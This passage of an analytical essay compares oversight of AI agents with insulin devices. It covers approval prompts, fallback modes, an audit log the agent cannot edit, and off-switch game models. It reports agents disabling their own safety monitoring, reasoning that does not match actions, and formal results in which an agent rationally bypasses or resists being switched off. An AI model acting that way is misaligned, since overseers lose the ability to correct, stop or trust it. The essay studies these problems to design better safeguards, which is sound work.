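Users also need to be able to tell an agent how much a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate commands for rejecting one action and for ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told "don't pay this invoice" could still email the supplier about it, but an agent told "leave this supplier to me" could not.

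People do override agents when they are present to do so. In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* puts this at more than 40% for the most experienced users, who also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent during the day, but a user who is asleep can't do it. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

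Stopping an agent can't undo messages and payments it has already sent. Bengio and colleagues therefore want agents to have undo functions, including ways to reverse a group of actions together. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A longer delay could help the shop more. Replies written at 02:00 could go out at 07:30, and payments to suppliers who aren't delivering that morning could go out at 08:00, so that the owner can cancel any of them over breakfast.

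### The state after a fault

Claude Code already has a fallback mode. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. This works well when a programmer is at the desk, but at 03:00 the agent would stop and wait, and the shop's customers would hear nothing. The MiniMed 670G had a similar weakness at night.

The shop's fallback should do whatever is useful and carries little risk. The gate releases no more payments and saves all replies as drafts. An automatic message tells customers that the owner will answer in the morning. Her rent still goes out because she set it up as a standing order at the bank, which doesn't depend on the agent. She decided on the standing order in advance, like a fixed basal rate.

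The gate enters this state if the bank fails to confirm a payment, if the log stops recording, or if the agent makes three forbidden requests in a row. The gate does not retry an unconfirmed payment, because the bank may have already made the payment and a retry would then pay the supplier twice. For the same reason, it does not resume by itself when the connection returns, and the owner has to check with the bank first.

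Few of these faults justify waking her. An alarm makes sense if money has gone to an account she never listed, since a quick call to the bank might recover it. An unconfirmed payment to a regular supplier can wait until seven.

### A log the agent cannot edit

The gate writes the log, and the agent cannot add or change entries. After a night when things went wrong, the log might contain the following.

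| Time | Entry | Night's total |
|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | Owner approves the plan; permissions start | $0 |
| 23:40 | Agent requests $180 for the paper supplier, citing invoice 311; gate allows it; bank confirms | $180 |
| 01:15 | Agent requests $150 for the courier, citing invoice 87; gate allows it; bank confirms | $330 |
| 02:05 | Agent requests $190 for the ink supplier; gate holds it because the total would reach $520 | $330 |
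| 02:40 | Agent requests $95 for the paper supplier, citing an email with new bank details; gate holds it because the account is not on the list | $330 |
| 03:50 | Agent requests $120 for the packaging supplier; gate allows it; bank does not reply | $450 |
| 03:51 | Gate enters fallback mode | $450 |
| 07:00 | Permissions end; owner receives two held payments and one unconfirmed payment | $450 |

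The gate counts the unconfirmed $120 as spent unless the bank confirms that it wasn't. The log doesn't show whether the packaging supplier received the money, but the owner can see from it exactly what to ask the bank.

The entry at 02:40 needs the most care. If the log recorded only that the gate had held a $95 payment to the paper supplier, she might release it without checking, since she pays that supplier every week. But the log also includes the email that prompted the request, which announced new bank details. Such emails are a common form of fraud, so she should phone the supplier on a number she already has. A log that met only the American minimum for insulin controllers would have left out the email.

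The log can also include the agent's own account of the night, as long as the gate labels it as the agent's. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning did not always match what had produced their answers. Practitioners seem to be aware of this problem. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record or audit log.

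### The case against heavy oversight

Every hold has a drawback, even when the limit works as designed, as it did here. The gate held a legitimate $190 payment at 02:05, so the ink supplier's van left without the shop's order, and a job due that day will be late.

Developers make the same complaint about approvals. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Teams that switch early may be more productive anyway, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but some gain is plausible when an agent no longer waits for clicks.

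Asking users to approve too much can also lead them to stop reviewing at all. Of the 105 reports in which user review had contributed to damaged or lost files, 80 involved people who had let the agent do everything without asking, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Other users keep the prompts but stop reading them. A developer with three hours to deliver told Salerno and colleagues that he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Approving work unread is worse than openly skipping review if a manager or customer believes that somebody checked it. Users' impressions are also a poor guide to how well oversight is working, since Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least.

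The case for automated checks doesn't justify leaving everything to them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that people who are seldom needed will be unable to help when they are. They propose keeping reviewers attentive by adding deliberate friction at important moments, training reviewers to recognise fatigue, and rotating them in organisations that have several.

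*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a design that ties each approval to the exact effect of an action, so that consent to one payment can't cover another. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks and needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task. A further simulation assumed that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Under that assumption, using fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

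For the shop owner, this favours a short morning list in which each item takes a little effort. To release the $95, she might have to type the last four digits of the new account from a paper invoice, which she couldn't do if the email was a fraud. She needs only one click for the ink. If she sees in the log that the $500 limit has held up legitimate orders on several nights in a month, she can raise it to $600.

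## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The print shop's spending limits work because money, like insulin, is a single quantity that a simple program can add up, but most of what agents do has no such measure. Agents also differ from devices in what happens when someone stops them, how long test results stay valid and who bears the consequences. The largest difference is that an agent can take its own off switch into account when it plans.

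### Open-ended actions and goals that no sensor reads

An insulin controller can give too much insulin or too little, and its manufacturer can test it across all the settings a user may choose. An agent with a mailbox, a web browser and a command line can delete, publish, buy or promise things in combinations nobody listed beforehand. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists this open-endedness among five features that set agents apart from earlier machine-learning systems, along with errors that build up over many steps, long gaps between human checks, access to outside systems, and interaction with other agents. An insulin pump also takes many steps with long gaps between human checks, but it has little of the other three features.

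A limit on each known danger therefore protects an agent's user less than it protects a patient. The alternative is to allow only listed actions. Zhu and Cai suggest that laboratory software confined to approved procedures may deserve more trust than an agent with a seemingly harmless job and unrestricted access to networks and passwords. But a short list removes much of the reason for using an agent.

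An agent's goal is also harder to check. A fingerstick will usually reveal a wrong glucose sensor reading, but no comparable test shows what a user meant. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes active files because their names match "old". Even an agent that follows an instruction exactly can fail the user, whereas a controller that brings glucose to 110 has done its job.

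Zhu and Cai want evidence that a task succeeded to come from outside the model's own account. This is easy to get for some tasks, since a programmer can run tests and a bank can confirm a payment. But only a person can judge whether a letter to a grieving customer struck the right tone, and they will probably do so after the agent has sent it.

### Stopping halfway

A paused brain stimulator returns to a fixed level that the clinician chose in advance, but an agent stopped in the middle of a task may have no preset state to return to. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move her to a later flight and presses stop just after it cancels her old ticket. She now has no flight, although stopping a minute earlier or later would have done no harm.

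*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has learned from the changes it has made in the world. A stop command ends the agent's work but does not restore a ticket the agent has already cancelled. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

Restarting has its own risks. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent that resumes after an interruption can repeat an action it has already taken, or act again on a permission it has already used up. The traveller could end up with two tickets. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offered any way to roll back an agent's actions.

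Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a safer order, such as reserving the new seat before cancelling the old one. They can also let the agent finish or reverse a linked pair of actions before it obeys an ordinary stop command. But an agent that decides when it is safe to stop has some control over whether it stops. The user therefore needs an emergency command that takes effect at once, even if it leaves linked actions incomplete.

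### Test results that go out of date

Regulators approve a device for a stated use and normally review significant changes to it. Zhu and Cai argue that an agent's results should be attributed to a configuration: the model, the software around it, the environment it works in, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the commands available to the model can change the outcome even with the same model. A good record with last month's model is therefore weak evidence about this month's, particularly if the agent has also gained new tools.

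Medicine has not given AI agents the freedom it gives insulin pumps. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 American developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025. They found that healthcare systems sold as "agentic" worked under near-total human oversight because of concerns about safety, regulation and liability. They also cite a meta-analysis in which only 5% of evaluations of agentic AI examined behaviour over time. Trials of insulin systems, by contrast, often follow people for three months or longer.

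Testing the parts separately doesn't solve this. In other cited research, medical agents that rarely made up information when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when developers linked them together, because one agent's errors became the next agent's input.

### People who never consented

A patient who accepts an implant mostly accepts risks to his own body, although he can hurt someone else if his glucose falls too low while he is driving. An AI agent's messages, purchases and decisions routinely affect other people. For example, a landlord may authorise an agent to reschedule repairs, but the tenant whose heating stays broken didn't consent and can't see the log.

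Zhu and Cai distinguish the people affected by an agent from the person who delegates to it, and say that those affected need their own ways to receive notice, contest a decision and obtain a remedy. For the tenant, this could mean a message that identifies the sender as an AI agent and gives the number of a person who can overrule it. The landlord's standing consent can't replace these protections, however carefully he limits it.

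### An agent can reason about being stopped

An insulin controller calculates a dose from glucose readings, active insulin and its settings. The calculation doesn't include the chance that the user will suspend delivery, so the controller can't choose a dose to make suspension less likely. An AI agent that plans ahead can treat a stop button or a monitor as an obstacle to finishing its task. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

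Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running until it has achieved the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can therefore resist being switched off without having a survival instinct.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In the paper's model, the agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether a particular action is good for her. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

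Suppose the action is worth +2 to her with probability 0.6 and −3 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0. She knows which case applies, but the agent doesn't.

Acting without asking: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0

Deferring to her: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

Deferring to the person is better because she blocks the action only when it would hurt her, and being switched off in that case doesn't set back the agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

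People make mistakes, however. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, she blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through:

Deferring: 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 2 + 0.4 × *e* × (−3) = 1.2 − 2.4*e*

Deferring is worth 0.96 at an error rate of 10%, 0.6 at 25%, and nothing at 50%, because at that rate her answer is no more informative than a coin toss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

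### When the person cannot follow events

The agent's confidence matters as much as the person's error rate. In the table, the payoffs stay at +2 and −3, and only the agent's confidence that the action is good varies.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which deferring is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
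| 60% | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.98 | 1.5% |

An agent that is 99% sure gains almost nothing by asking, so even a very reliable person makes too many mistakes to be worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child doesn't, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

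Someone who delegates overnight work is not a toddler, but may understand as little about a particular step. Such a person also tends to err in one direction, by approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's testers let through about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. If a person approved 97% of good actions and 86% of bad ones in the original example, deferring would be worth:

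0.6 × 0.97 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.86 × (−3) ≈ 0.13

That is about a ninth of its value with an informed person. A stop button that nobody is watching adds nothing to the value of acting without asking, because every action goes ahead.

Poor supervision therefore does more damage with an agent than with a pump. A drowsy user may fail to suspend insulin, but the pump still responds to the command as it normally would. An agent that reasons like the one in this game has less incentive to respect an override when it expects the person to misuse it. This strengthens the case for asking the person fewer, better questions and for keeping the stop control outside the agent, as the print shop's gate does.

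### Disputes over the game

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small chance of error can remove an AI assistant's incentive to ask. In its example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her benefit could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or not know what she wants. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob stops asking.

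Neth accepts that an assistant can rationally ignore a mistaken order if its starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to keep people safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs is probably just as hard. In response to the objection that such failures may be rare, Neth argues that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible.

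The person may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that has obtained code to delete some files. The code is for either the old or the new version of an operating system. The agent knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version her computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

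| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5, because it crashes |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse old-version code and approve new-version code, for an average result of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair does better if the agent runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the user on old-version code, even though she is perfectly rational and the agent has no goals other than hers.

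If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person somewhat more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make the agent defer less often, although it never makes the best achievable result worse. A more detailed permission prompt may therefore help the user without making the agent ask more often.

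The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* also questions the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that asking has no drawbacks. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, and a corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off.) If there are 100 rounds and the user answers the first proposal with "switch off", the agent may stay on to propose something else. Letting her also answer "wait" fixes this, because "switch off" then means that she wants none of the alternatives either. Asking about small, simple steps would reduce errors in her answers, but a household robot that asks before picking up each mug would be useless.

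The disobedient agents in the post mostly pause or look for more information, and seldom carry out the action that the person rejected. This is only limited reassurance about agents with real passwords, because the finding comes from simple models.

An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, using an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure of the colour but not of the paperclips, so its uncertainty gives it no reason to let anyone stop the plan. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies that an agent with a correct model of how people err could still learn from them, and that the problem is a wrong model or wrong starting beliefs. This reply narrows the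 objection but does not remove it, because nobody has a fully correct model of human error.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how programming errors in what an agent takes to be valuable can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey therefore recommends studying systems whose obedience depends on fewer things being correct, such as one small verified module. The short, formally verified dosing function in GlucOS follows the same principle.

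Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives the agent five objectives, ranked so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Deference comes first, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. The agent would wait for an answer even at 99% confidence, because deference ranks above the value of acting. Nayebi proves guarantees for tasks with many steps and for agents that create other agents, and allows for some error in what the agent has learned. The remaining difficulty is building an agent that has these objectives in this order.

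It is also uncertain how well these models describe current agents. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The game is more useful for identifying which incentives to avoid creating than for predicting what a particular agent will do.

### Actions that agents can rehearse, delay or undo

Some differences make agents easier to control than devices. An agent can run a clean-up script on a copy of the user's folder and list what it would delete, whereas nobody can try a dose of insulin on an exact copy of the patient. Most office work is also less urgent than defibrillation, so a newsletter, for example, can wait three hours for someone to read it.

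*POLAR* (2026) describes several systems built on these advantages. ToolEmu imitates an agent's tools in a closed environment so that developers can look for dangerous actions before release. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and carries out these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. STRATUS saves checkpoints and keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. An insulin pump has no equivalent way to reverse a dose it has already delivered.

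Many digital actions are still permanent. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools that agents can use. Of these, 333 only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, they rated 31 as fully reversible, 115 as irreversible and the rest in between. These are draft ratings made with AI help, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings, again with AI help, he agreed with 75 and judged 67 of the tools harder to reverse than first rated. The true share of irreversible tools may therefore be higher.

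An exact undo is possible only if somebody saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The last requirement rules out most messages, because people who read a post can still remember it after it is deleted. Even simple file changes often don't meet all three requirements. In recorded agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi found 59 cases in which an agent added text to a file. Only 15 met the researchers' conditions for a private backup, and all 15 were restored exactly in simulation.

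An undo can also destroy someone else's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed both changes. A method that compared the versions kept the person's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. An undo button should therefore check whether anyone has changed the file since the agent did, and show the user any conflict before restoring anything.
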